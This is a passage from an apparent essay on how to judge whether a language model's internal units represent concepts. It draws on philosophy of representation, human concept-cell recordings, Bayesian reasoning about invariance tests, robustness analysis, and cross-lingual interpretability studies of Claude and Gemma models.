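Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that an electrode in the right place could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs also trigger it. The second condition would then hardly ever hold. The same problem arises in language models, because a researcher can set the dog unit to any value by steering. Fodor's defenders could perhaps count only causes that arrive through the senses, or through the text in a model's case. It is harder to answer the complaint that the theory reverses the order of explanation. The theory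 requires that foxes' power to trigger the state depend on dogs' power to do so. The natural explanation for this dependence is that the state already means dog and foxes look like dogs, but this assumes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain.

Several independent routes to the same state helped Dretske's account, but they are a problem for Fodor's. If the sight of a dog and the sound of its bark each trigger the state separately, breaking either link leaves the other intact, so there may be no basic link on which the rest depend. The links from "dog", "chien" and "собака" could be independent in the same way. Asymmetric dependence therefore looks doubtful as a definition of meaning. It is more useful as a reminder to ask how the unit would behave if some of its causes were missing, because a list of causes is not enough.

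### Constancy, use and combination

When a tennis ball flies towards someone, its image on the retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. White paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Psychologists call this *perceptual constancy*. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge made it the mark of perceptual representation, arguing that a sensory state represents something only if it exercises a constancy. A perception of a rock's size can be accurate or inaccurate, while the pain of sitting on the rock is neither. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, stresses that Burge distinguishes representing from merely carrying information, and that he does not require an animal to have language or to know what defines the thing it perceives.

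Invariance under translation looks much like perceptual constancy, since the response stays the same while the input varies greatly. But Burge was writing about perception, so the comparison with text is only an analogy. Constancy also doesn't solve the list problem. One can always describe a state that tracks the size of a ball as tracking "this patch of the retina or that patch or that one", and Garson regards constancy as just one way of having Dretske's many routes. Size constancy is impressive because it extends to distances at which the person has never seen the ball, whereas a stored list of translations doesn't extend to forms that aren't on it.

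Ruth Millikan started from how a representation is used. Her standard case is a frog that flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. The frog's visual system sends a signal to a mechanism whose job is to catch food. The mechanism can do its job in the usual way only if the signal coincides with food, so the signal represents food. Light and the image on the retina don't feed the frog, so this account rules them out as what the signal represents without appealing to learning.

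Millikan's theory can also give strange results. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each dawn to see something red, and happen to avoid the predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their state represents the absence of predators, because that is what kept them alive, although they only look for red. So use matters, but a response may not be about the thing that makes it useful.

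Under Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*, someone who can think that Rex is asleep and that Felix is hungry should also be able to think that Rex is hungry and that Felix is asleep. *The generality of particular thought* states the general rule that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G* or *H*, and that *b* or *c* is *F*, for some reasonable range of each. If a supposed concept of a dog could occur only in the thought "the dog is asleep", it would be a response to that whole situation, with no separate part about dogs.

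Philosophers disagree about how strict the generality constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one, and Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, observe that philosophers have invoked the constraint for different purposes. A weak version is enough for testing a model. The model should be able to combine the concept of a dog with many ordinary properties and actions, including some combinations that are rare in its training text, but it matters little whether the model can entertain the thought that a dog is an even number.

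### Four criteria and three thought experiments

These arguments suggest four criteria for saying that the dog unit represents dogs. Dretske's many routes suggest *invariance*, preferably across forms that nobody listed in advance. Fodor's foxes suggest *discrimination*, because no response counts as an error unless dogs can be distinguished from things that resemble them. Millikan's frog suggests *use*, meaning that the rest of the system must use the response in a way that makes sense if the response is about dogs. Evans adds *combination* with other concepts. None of these philosophers proposed all four, and someone who accepts only one of their theories could drop some of them. The criteria are more useful as separate questions than as a single definition, since a system may meet one and fail another.

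The systems in the table are thought experiments, not reports of anything that researchers have built or measured.

| System | Invariance | Discrimination | Use | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation dictionary | Only for stored words | Dog from cat, but not dog from @ sign | Finds translations | No |
| Topic detector | Yes, even without the word "dog" | Poor among related subjects | Possible, such as sorting articles | No |
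| Unit that picks up an invented word | Yes, including a new form | Depends on a control | Needs a further test | Needs a further test |

A translation dictionary program stores "dog", "chien" and "собака" under one entry number. The number is perfectly invariant across those words, and the program uses it to look up translations. But because the program stores strings, it assigns the same number to "собака" when the word means the @ sign, as it can in Russian. It also has no number for "It barked at the postman and wagged its tail", which describes a dog without naming one.

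The topic detector is a unit whose activation rises whenever a passage in any language concerns dogs. It handles the barking sentence and is low for an email address, but it is also high for a passage about leashes and kennels in which no dog appears. It is high for both "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog", as a good concept of a dog would be, since there is a dog in both. But because the unit gives only one number for the whole passage, the system cannot combine it with other units in a way that keeps track of who bit whom.

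Testing a model with an invented word is a version of Dretske's open-ended learning. Suppose a model reads "A tolver is a dog" and, a few lines later, "The tolver had fallen asleep", and the dog unit fires at "tolver". No list learned in training could contain that word. This is much better evidence against a fixed list than the unit firing for a fourth or fifth real language would be, because words from those languages might already have been on the list.

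The result still has two possible explanations that don't involve a concept. First, the model might copy the unit's response to "dog" onto any word that the text equates with "dog", in which case it has a list and a rule for extending it. A researcher can guard against this with a definition that contains none of the listed words, such as "A tolver is the tame animal that barks and descends from wolves." Second, the unit may respond because the surrounding text is about dogs, as the topic detector would. A control for this keeps the description but gives the new word a different meaning, such as "The tame animal that barks and descends from wolves was drinking. A tolver is the bowl it drinks from." The unit's activation should then be high for the animal and low at "tolver" in a later sentence about washing the bowl. Passing both tests would still not show use or combination. To test those,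 a researcher could ask the model how many legs a tolver has, or what happens when a tolver chases a cat, and then check whether the answers depend on the unit.

A model normally retains what it learns from a definition only while the definition is in its context, whereas Dretske had in mind lasting changes in an animal. This difference has little effect on the argument against a fixed list, but the model has learned the word in a weaker sense than a person would.

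### Concept cells in the human brain

The closest thing to a dog unit found in a living brain comes from patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons place electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons, and researchers can use the electrodes to record single neurons while the patients look at pictures. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the most famous example in 2005. As *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts, one neuron in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places.

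Another neuron in the same study responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. In one later set of tests, researchers showed a patient three pictures of the person a neuron responded to and also presented the person's name in writing and in a computer's voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that fired to all of these for the television host Oprah Winfrey, and another that did so for Saddam Hussein. A face, a printed name and a spoken name have even less in common physically than "dog" and "собака", so responding to all three is a very demanding kind of invariance. Quian Quiroga called such neurons *concept cells*.

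Concept neurons, which respond to both a picture and the matching written name, are a minority even among highly selective neurons. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them, about 27%, also responded to the matching written name. For the other 228, the test supported only the claim that they responded to the picture. However, a unit that responded to nothing might have qualified as a concept neuron if the researchers had shown its preferred person.

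These cells discriminate less sharply than their popular image suggests. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and did not fire when Aniston stood beside Brad Pitt. The 80 contrast pictures that did not make it fire cannot have included any picture of Kudrow that did, so they made the neuron look like a detector for one woman when it may have had as much to do with the series. The Oprah Winfrey neuron also responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

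This seems to be a general pattern. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, used patients' own ratings and a web-based measure to determine how closely people and places were associated. When a neuron responded to more than one of them, they were typically related. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* found that most neurons of this kind fired no differently to the various things that set them off, so one could not tell from the neuron which of them the patient was looking at. Some associations look personal or accidental. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* shows a neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*

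Such links can form quickly. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) paired pictures of people with pictures of unrelated places, as if the patient had met the person there. Within a few trials, many neurons that had responded to one picture began to fire to the other. This is open-ended learning, but not quite the kind Dretske needed. His rat learns new signs *of the snake*, whereas the place these neurons linked to a person is no sign of that person's presence outside the experiment. The recordings therefore support Slater's objection that learning does not guarantee that a state continues to stand for the same thing. They also give a good reason to include the control with the bowl in the invented-word test.

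The patients may still have been able to tell Aniston from Kudrow even though the single neuron did not distinguish them. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* argues that a whole group of cells represents each concept, and groups that overlap can still differ. Likewise, a language model's dog unit could respond to wolves while the model as a whole distinguishes dogs from wolves. The researcher would then have to look for the concept in several units together.

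There is some evidence that the brain uses the responses of concept neurons. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of them fired at a picture of something else only when the task required comparing it with the neuron's own concept. A neuron that only detected pictures of its concept would not do this. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, found that concept neurons fired more on trials that patients later remembered. Both results are correlations, however, and extra attention to a picture might separately increase the firing and improve memory.

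### What a probe can read

Neurons earlier in the visual pathway respond in a more graded way. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) note in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that differences in these neurons' responses can be used to distinguish one picture from another. So a classifier could perhaps identify Jennifer Aniston from these cells even if none of them is invariant across pictures of her. An outside observer can extract information from a system well before the system has put it into a form that deserves to be called a concept.

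The height of the column in a mercury thermometer depends on the temperature and, slightly, on the air pressure, so someone who knew the temperature could work out the pressure from the column. But nobody would call the thermometer a representation of air pressure, because its makers and users use the column to measure temperature. Similarly, a layer's activations at "dog" probably contain enough information to recover the word's length or first letter, whether or not the model ever uses that information.

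A probe can also learn the list of forms from its training data. Suppose a layer represents "dog", "chien" and "собака" as three unrelated patterns. A researcher can still easily train a probe to detect all three by labeling examples of each as "dog", even though the model does not group them. A better test is to train the probe only on English and French and then try it on Russian, since success would suggest that the model itself groups the words.

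Success in Russian would still be evidence only of invariance. In Dretske's later theory, as Stephen Stich summarises it, a state that indicates something becomes a representation when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it indicates. A probe is the researcher's instrument, and its sensible response to the dog direction does not show whether any later layer responds to it. A more permissive theory would not make the probe's success much stronger evidence of representation. Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* defends the view, against stricter accounts such as Burge's, that many simple detectors are genuine representations, but even those detectors trigger a particular effect in the system they belong to. If a researcher deleted the dog direction and none of the model's answers changed, the probe would have found information about dogs that, as far as anyone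 could tell, the model was not using.

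## How strongly invariance supports the conceptual hypothesis

It takes a good deal of work to find out whether a unit discriminates, whether the model uses it and whether it combines with other concepts, so researchers often have only an invariance result to go on. The inference from that result to the conceptual hypothesis has four premises:

1. The change preserved the meaning.
2. The response stayed the same.
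3. If the response tracked surface form, it would have changed.
4. No other rival hypothesis predicts that it would stay the same.

If all four are true, the natural conclusion is that the response tracks the content.

The premise about meaning depends on the quality of the translation or paraphrase, and whether the response stayed the same depends on what counts as the same. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) scores a model as consistent on a question if it is right in every language or wrong in every language. A model that named Paris, Madrid and Vienna as the capital of Italy in three languages would count as consistent. The paper also compares the model's written reasoning, because the same answer can follow from different steps.

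The third premise, that a response to surface form would have changed, is the one that usually fails. Translation changes only some features of surface form. Numerals, most punctuation and the rough length of a sentence survive translation into Russian, so a unit that tracks any of these will pass the invariance test. So will a unit that tracks a stored list of translations. A researcher who shows that a response doesn't depend on spelling has refuted only one surface hypothesis, but she can easily write as if she had refuted all of them.

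The last premise is about rival hypotheses that don't involve surface form, such as the hypothesis that the model is only detecting a topic. Nobody can establish this premise completely, because a representation of Quine's undetached dog-parts would be just as invariant under translation as a representation of dogs. In practice, the premise means that no rival worth taking seriously predicts the same result.

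### Putting numbers on the evidence

Since researchers can seldom be certain of the last two premises, it is better to ask how much an invariance result should change their confidence. Probability theory gives a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(invariance | concept) / P(invariance | surface)

The prior and posterior odds are the odds on the conceptual hypothesis before and after the test. P(invariance | concept) is the probability that the response stays the same if the conceptual hypothesis is true, and P(invariance | surface) is the probability that it stays the same if a surface hypothesis is true. This form of the rule assumes that one of these hypotheses is true, so P(invariance | surface) also has to cover rivals like the topic detector.

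A unit that responds to "hospital" is a better illustration here than the dog unit, because "hospital" resembles its French translation, "hôpital", while "dog" looks nothing like "chien". If the unit represents hospitals, it will probably respond to the French too, though the translator may make a mistake or the model may read French imperfectly. A unit that tracks spelling might well respond too. Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. A response to the French then multiplies the odds that the unit represents hospitals by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. A researcher who began with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, should end at about 24%.

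Suppose the researcher rewords the English sentence so that it mentions only "a place where doctors treat patients", and translates that into Russian. A unit that tracks surface form then has very little to respond to. If its chance of passing is 0.05, and the chance for a unit that represents the concept is 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the researcher's confidence should rise from 20% to about 82%.

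The two tests differ only in P(invariance | surface). Raising the other probability from 0.9 to 1 would hardly have affected either result, so it is better to choose changes to the text that a surface tracker would fail than changes that the model is sure to handle. The calculation's weak point is the 0.05, because nobody knows the true value. One could estimate it by running the same test on units that plainly track spelling, such as a unit that fires on any word ending in "-tal", and measuring the fraction that pass.

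### Why a second Romance language adds little

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains that results can be multiplied together only if they are independent given each hypothesis. Adding a Spanish test to the French one would then give 1.3 × 1.3, or roughly 1.7. But for the results to be independent if the unit tracks spelling, its success in French would have to leave its chances in Spanish unchanged.

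Adding a Spanish test to the French one provides almost no further evidence that a unit represents the concept of a hospital. The Spanish word is "hospital", spelled exactly as in English, so a unit that tracks spelling loosely enough to accept "hôpital" will almost certainly accept it too. If such a unit has a 0.96 chance of passing in Spanish after passing in French, and a genuine hospital unit has a 0.98 chance, then passing the Spanish test multiplies the odds in favor of the conceptual hypothesis by only 1.02. The two tests together still give a factor of about 1.3.

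The same thing can happen with languages that have nothing in common. The 0.05 for Russian is an average over different kinds of surface unit. Suppose that 95 in every 100 track spelling and always fail in Russian, while the other 5 have learned a list of translations and always pass. If a unit passes, the only surface explanation left is that it has learned a list, and a list that includes the Russian expression probably includes the Chinese one too. Testing the unit in Chinese then adds little evidence, even though Chinese script looks like neither English nor Russian. The researcher needs a test that a unit relying on a list would fail, such as one that uses the invented word "tolver".

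Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, turns this into a general account of when a further test is worth running. It adds support if it can eliminate a rival explanation that the earlier tests left standing. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jostling about in water. Brown first suspected the unusual size and shape of these grains, but pollen from other plants moved in the same way. The cause could still have been some vital force in living matter, and testing yet more pollens would not have excluded that. So Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. (Physicists later attributed the motion to the molecules of the liquid.)

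Brown's experiments were nearly identical except for the powder, and Schupbach uses them to argue that useful tests need not be independent, or even very different from one another. For example, switching Serbian text between its two scripts changes it much less than translating it into Chinese, but the switch is an excellent test of whether a unit tracks particular letters, and it tests almost nothing else. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits where scientists compare theoretical models. Translation tests are experiments, like Brown's, so those limits don't seem to apply here.

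### Traits and methods

Psychologists had a similar problem measuring personality. Two tests of honesty may agree because both measure honesty, or because both are questionnaires and some people tick "yes" to everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that separating them requires measuring several traits with several methods. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits.

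One of their examples uses data from Kelley and Krey (1934). Schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The table gives some of the correlations (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), with a rough equivalent for a language model.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy twice, both times by classmates' ratings | .82 | An English sentence and a light rewording |
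| Courtesy by ratings, courtesy by word association | .13 | An English sentence and its Russian translation |
| Courtesy and honesty, both by ratings | .74 | Two English sentences with different meanings |
| Courtesy by ratings, honesty by word association | .06 | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one |

Children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy agreed far better with their ratings of honesty than with the other measure of courtesy, presumably because children who liked a classmate gave high marks for everything. Campbell and Fiske saw strong effects of method in these results and almost no validity.

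Lindsey and colleagues compared translations with unrelated texts in the same two languages, which amounts to comparing the second row with the last. Campbell and Fiske also require the second row to exceed the last, and remark that this may seem too obvious to state, although many tests fail it. They add a harder requirement, that the second row should exceed the third. For example, a unit that supposedly represents dogs should respond more similarly to "The dog is asleep" and its Russian translation than to "The dog is asleep" and "The cat is asleep". This is a reasonable requirement for a single unit, but it may be too strict for a whole layer, because a model has to keep track of which language it is reading in order to reply in it.

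Agreeing too closely with measures of other things can also discredit a measure. Campbell and Fiske describe a five-part test of "social intelligence" in which three parts correlated with one another at .23 to .31, and with three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at .29 to .48. There was no sign that the first test measured anything separate from the second. Similarly, a supposed dog unit that responded just as strongly to leashes and kennels would show no sign of representing dogs in particular.

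The problem also arises in evaluating language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both kinds of validity as grounds for trusting that a set of benchmarks measures a general capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds in 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 models. A shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings more strongly than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. They also found that BBQ, a common benchmark for social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks when scored by accuracy. A typical BBQ question asks which of two people is strong when the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may name the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

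Unlike Campbell and Fiske's ideal, these benchmarks do not measure every concept in every format, so they separate concept from format only approximately. Still, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of whether they refuse too much, as one would expect if the two kinds of benchmark measure different things.

### Agreement between independent methods

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended Campbell's approach to science in general. He calls a result *robust* if several independent methods lead to it. The researcher applies the methods, looks for what stays the same, determines how far the agreement extends, and explains where it fails. This approach is attractive because if each of three methods has a one in ten chance of misleading her, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead her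 is one in a thousand. For the dog unit, the three methods might be testing it with a translation, testing it with an invented word, and running an experiment in which she switches it off.

Methods can also agree because none of them responds to anything, like the dictionary features that never activate. Wimsatt reads discriminant validity as a safeguard against this.

The main objection is that methods which look independent often share an error. Wimsatt himself gives an example. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour one whole group of animals over another, and almost all of the models implied that it rarely matters. Michael Wade then found a large effect in experiments on flour beetles. He went back to the twelve models and discovered that each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which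 worked against group selection. The models agreed because of these assumptions, even though different people had built them, some of them sympathetic to the idea.

Using different equipment doesn't remove the danger either. Stegenga and Menon describe how cell biologists in the 1950s and 1960s reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. The biologists prepared samples in several ways, used both electron and light microscopes, and stained living bacteria. Most biologists now think the mesosome was an artifact, partly because new ways of preparing the samples gave different results.

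Translation tests carry the same risk. If a researcher uses one program to translate 200 sentences into ten languages, all ten tests share the program's flaws. For example, the program might copy every brand name in Latin letters, and a unit that tracks brand names would then pass all ten tests for that one reason. Wimsatt's one-in-a-thousand figure applies only after someone has checked for shared flaws like this, and it is hard to know when they have checked enough.

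### Keeping selection and testing apart

Researchers cannot test a representation with the same change, such as translation, that they used to select or train it. For example, a researcher may search a dictionary for features that respond alike to English and French, choose one, and then report that it is invariant between the two languages. Every feature she could have chosen would have passed this test, whether or not it represents a concept. The probability of passing is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so the result does not change the odds.

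The search provides some evidence, but it should be counted only once, and the prior odds may be very low. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, of which 1,000 track concepts and the rest track surface form. Suppose also that 90% of the concept features and 5% of the others pass the Russian test. Screening the whole dictionary then yields 900 concept features and 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of the features that pass track concepts, even though passing multiplies the odds by 18. A second, independent test of the same strength would raise this share to about a quarter.

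*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for features that recur when two versions of Google's Gemma translate between English, Chinese and Japanese. Each translation setting had between 42 and 206 consistent features, and in both versions 22 features appeared in all four settings. The paper uses this recurrence only to find candidates, which it then tests by intervening on the model.

New sentences in the same languages do not satisfy the rule, so a probe trained on English and French still needs a test in Russian. But testing on new sentences is much better than reusing the old ones. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the error of reusing the same data, which neuroscientists call double dipping. In its example, researchers find that a treatment has no effect on a population of neurons as a whole. They then group the neurons by their earlier activity and find that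 the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were probably quiet by chance at the first measurement, so their activity would have risen anyway. Similarly, if a researcher picks the ten features with the highest similarity scores between English and French, some will have scored high by chance, and their scores will fall on new sentences.

Some philosophers think a general ban on using data twice is too strict. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, judges evidence by whether so good a fit would have been improbable if the hypothesis were false. She gives the example of a dent someone left in her parked Camaro. She searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police had the driver of one such car back up into hers, and the fit was perfect, with silver paint chips on the fin. Although she had used the dent to find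 the car, it was still good evidence against the driver, because an innocent car was very unlikely to match so well. Steele and Werndl (2015), in *Model-Selection Theory*, also find the ban too crude, and draw on a case from climate science.

Mayo contrasts the hunt for the car with a search most people would distrust, in which a researcher looks through 20 unrelated factors for a statistically significant correlation. Such a search will find at least one by chance more than half the time. Searching a dictionary of features for invariance seems much closer to this second search, since tens of thousands of surface features may pass. The strict rule is therefore a sensible default for features, even if it has exceptions elsewhere.

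### What a failure shows

A model can have a concept and still fail a translation test because it doesn't know the other language well. Similarly, someone who speaks only English can have the concept of a dog without understanding the Russian word "собака". A failure therefore counts against the conceptual hypothesis only if the model otherwise handles the new language or wording well.

A failure is weaker evidence against the concept when the model reads the test language badly. If, as in the earlier figures, a genuine hospital unit passes the Russian test with probability 0.9 and a surface unit with probability 0.05, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence. If the model reads a language so badly that even a genuine unit passes only 40% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. A pass still multiplies them by 0.4/0.05,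 or 8, so a test in a difficult language can support the hypothesis much more than it can weaken it.

Suppose a model correctly answers in English that the Akita, a dog breed, comes from Japan, but names the wrong country when asked in Russian. It may have misread the question, perhaps because the breed's Russian name splits into unfamiliar tokens. It may have read the question correctly but failed to retrieve the stored fact. Or it may have retrieved the fact but failed to produce the right Russian word. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes early layers specific to the input language and final layers that specialise again in the output language. Reading and production could therefore each fail in Russian even if the two languages shared all the processing in between.

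To help tell these apart, the researcher can ask the question in Russian but request the answer in English. She can also ask the model to translate the question into English, then ask it the translated question separately.

| What went wrong | Russian question, English answer | Translation into English, then the question again |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | Wrong | The translation contains the mistake |
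| Reaching the stored fact | Wrong | The translation is correct, and so is the answer to it |
| Producing the answer in Russian | Right | The translation is correct, and so is the answer to it |

These patterns are not conclusive. A model may process a question more accurately when translating it than when answering it, and it may have several problems at once. Activation patching gives a more direct check. If the model misread the breed's name, copying the activations at "Akita" from the English run into the Russian one should correct the answer. If it read the name correctly, the copy should make little difference, and the researcher can check whether later activations encode "Japan". If they do and the Russian answer is still wrong, the fault is probably in production.

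Comparing different kinds of change can also show where instability comes from. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) adapt Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models, with paraphrase and translation as two of the methods. They attribute instability to the step between languages if a model's answers shift a lot under translation but hardly at all under paraphrase, and treat it as general if the answers shift under every kind of change. They restrict this approach to matters such as political opinion, where answers can differ by degree, and exclude arithmetic and computer code, where one wrong character can change the whole result.

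Sometimes researchers miss invariance because of how they measure it. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many pictures of Mars to bring out faint details. Their program removed the moon Deimos as noise because it was in a different place in each picture. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to find it. A researcher who compares the fifth token of an English sentence with the fifth token of its Russian translation could similarly miss a dog unit, because the word for "dog" may be in a different position in each sentence.

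Scoring can create the same illusion. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of models with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others. Those four let the model answer freely but required its answer to match a label exactly, and HELM's prompts included worked examples while those of Desai and colleagues did not. They attribute the disagreement to formatting. A model that knows the answer but adds a few words to it will fail an exact-match test.

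With so many explanations available, researchers may be tempted to excuse every failure. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, points out that different methods usually disagree, and argues that an appeal to robustness is then "worse than useless". In his example, doctors' experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it spreads through the air. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies with lessons from clinical research. Stegenga's worry is less serious for language models than for influenza, because a researcher can rerun the same model on the same question and change one thing at a time.

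Any explanation that excuses a failure of invariance should therefore have its own evidence. A researcher who blames misreading, for example, should be able to show a bad translation or a wrong answer that patching corrects. If the model translates a Russian sentence about a dog correctly and answers questions about the dog, but the supposed dog unit stays near zero at every token, that unit is not the model's general representation of dogs. It may still represent dogs in English, or be one of several units that represent dogs together, but those are different hypotheses and need new tests.

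## Shared features across languages, scripts and wordings

Researchers have looked for invariance inside models from several companies and have nearly always found some. A text and its translation activate more of the same features than two unrelated texts do. It is harder to say how much of the response stays the same when the surface form changes, and how far the invariance extends beyond well-represented languages like English.

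In an early result from a large commercial model, Templeton and colleagues reported in May 2024 that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same thing in several languages. Some also respond to pictures, although the researchers trained their dictionary only on activations from text. They tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on Wikipedia sentences about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets so that a feature that recognised only the English name would not pass. In every sentence, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature. A stored list of names could still explain this, because the bridge has a standard name in each language, but it would not explain the response to photographs well, since they usually have no name in them.

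Templeton and colleagues had better evidence for a feature that responds to mistakes in computer code, because they also tested it on text that should not activate it. The feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in directions telling someone to "turn rihgt". It also fired on a division by zero, which contains no misspelling. The dog unit needed the same kind of test, using "собака" in an email address. The researchers picked these features by hand, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

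### Finding the opposite of "small"

For the task described earlier, finding the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues traced which of Claude 3.5 Haiku's active features contributed to the next word. The steps were much the same each time:

1. Features at "small", "petit" or "小" represent small size.
2. Features at the end of the prompt represent the task of finding an opposite.
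3. Together these lead to features for large size.
4. Other features track the language of the prompt and help to select the English, French or Chinese word.

Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every prompt. A feature can therefore be active in three languages but strongly influence the answer in only one or two.

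The researchers then swapped one part at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the features that track the prompt's language, the model answered in the new language.

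These swaps are better evidence than the shared features alone, which a translation dictionary could imitate. The model could combine small size with a different task, and the same task with a different word, which is some evidence that it meets the criterion of combination. But the study covers only one kind of sentence, and the synonym swap required unnaturally strong activations, six times those in the prompt that the features came from.

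To test whether the pattern was general, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with Claude's French and Chinese translations of them. Features overlapped most in the middle layers and little in the first and last, where the model reads and produces text in a particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in models trained for the study on different mixtures of languages, with nearly identical representations across languages and language-specific processing in later layers.

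The proportion of features common to two languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. The increase was especially clear between Chinese and the two European languages. These pairs are a stronger test of shared concepts because Chinese shares neither a script nor much vocabulary with the other two.

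### What a high baseline means

Karne avoided the problem of inexact translation by using the two scripts of Serbian. The study, published in March 2026, uses 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence appears in English, in Latin-script Serbian and in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and listed the features active at the last token of each sentence.

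The table gives the average Jaccard overlap over all five models. The right-hand column converts this into *s*, the number of features two sentences would share if each had 100 active features. The overlap is then *s*/(200 − *s*), which can be solved for *s*.

| Sentences compared | Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.58 | 73 |
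| A sentence in one script, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32 |

Two unrelated Serbian sentences share almost half their features. Karne does not identify these features, but the choice of token probably explains many of them. Most written sentences end in a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, and features for "end of a sentence" or "Serbian text" would be active there whatever the sentence was about. Two versions of the same sentence share 73 features and unrelated sentences share 44, so only the additional 29 are evidence of shared meaning.

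The baseline matters even more when comparing models. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to about 0.21. The gap between related and unrelated sentences therefore grew from about 0.08 to about 0.44, more because of better discrimination than greater invariance. The smallest model's 0.50 was weak evidence of shared meaning because it was barely above the baseline. However, each model has its own dictionary, so some of the change may be due to the dictionaries rather than the models.

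Karne argues that the second row of the table is evidence against memorisation, because a sentence in one script would rarely appear in the training text beside its paraphrase in the other. This is a good argument against memorised pairs of sentences, but a weaker one against memorised pairs of words, since a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original's words, and a model could have learned that "pas" and "пас" go together. Thirty sets of sentences is also a small sample, and Karne did not test whether the shared features affect what the model does.

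### Changing script, wording and language separately

Karne followed this in June 2026 with a larger study that used 300 sentences, the native-speaker checks described earlier, and all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. It changed one property of a text at a time, then all of them together.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
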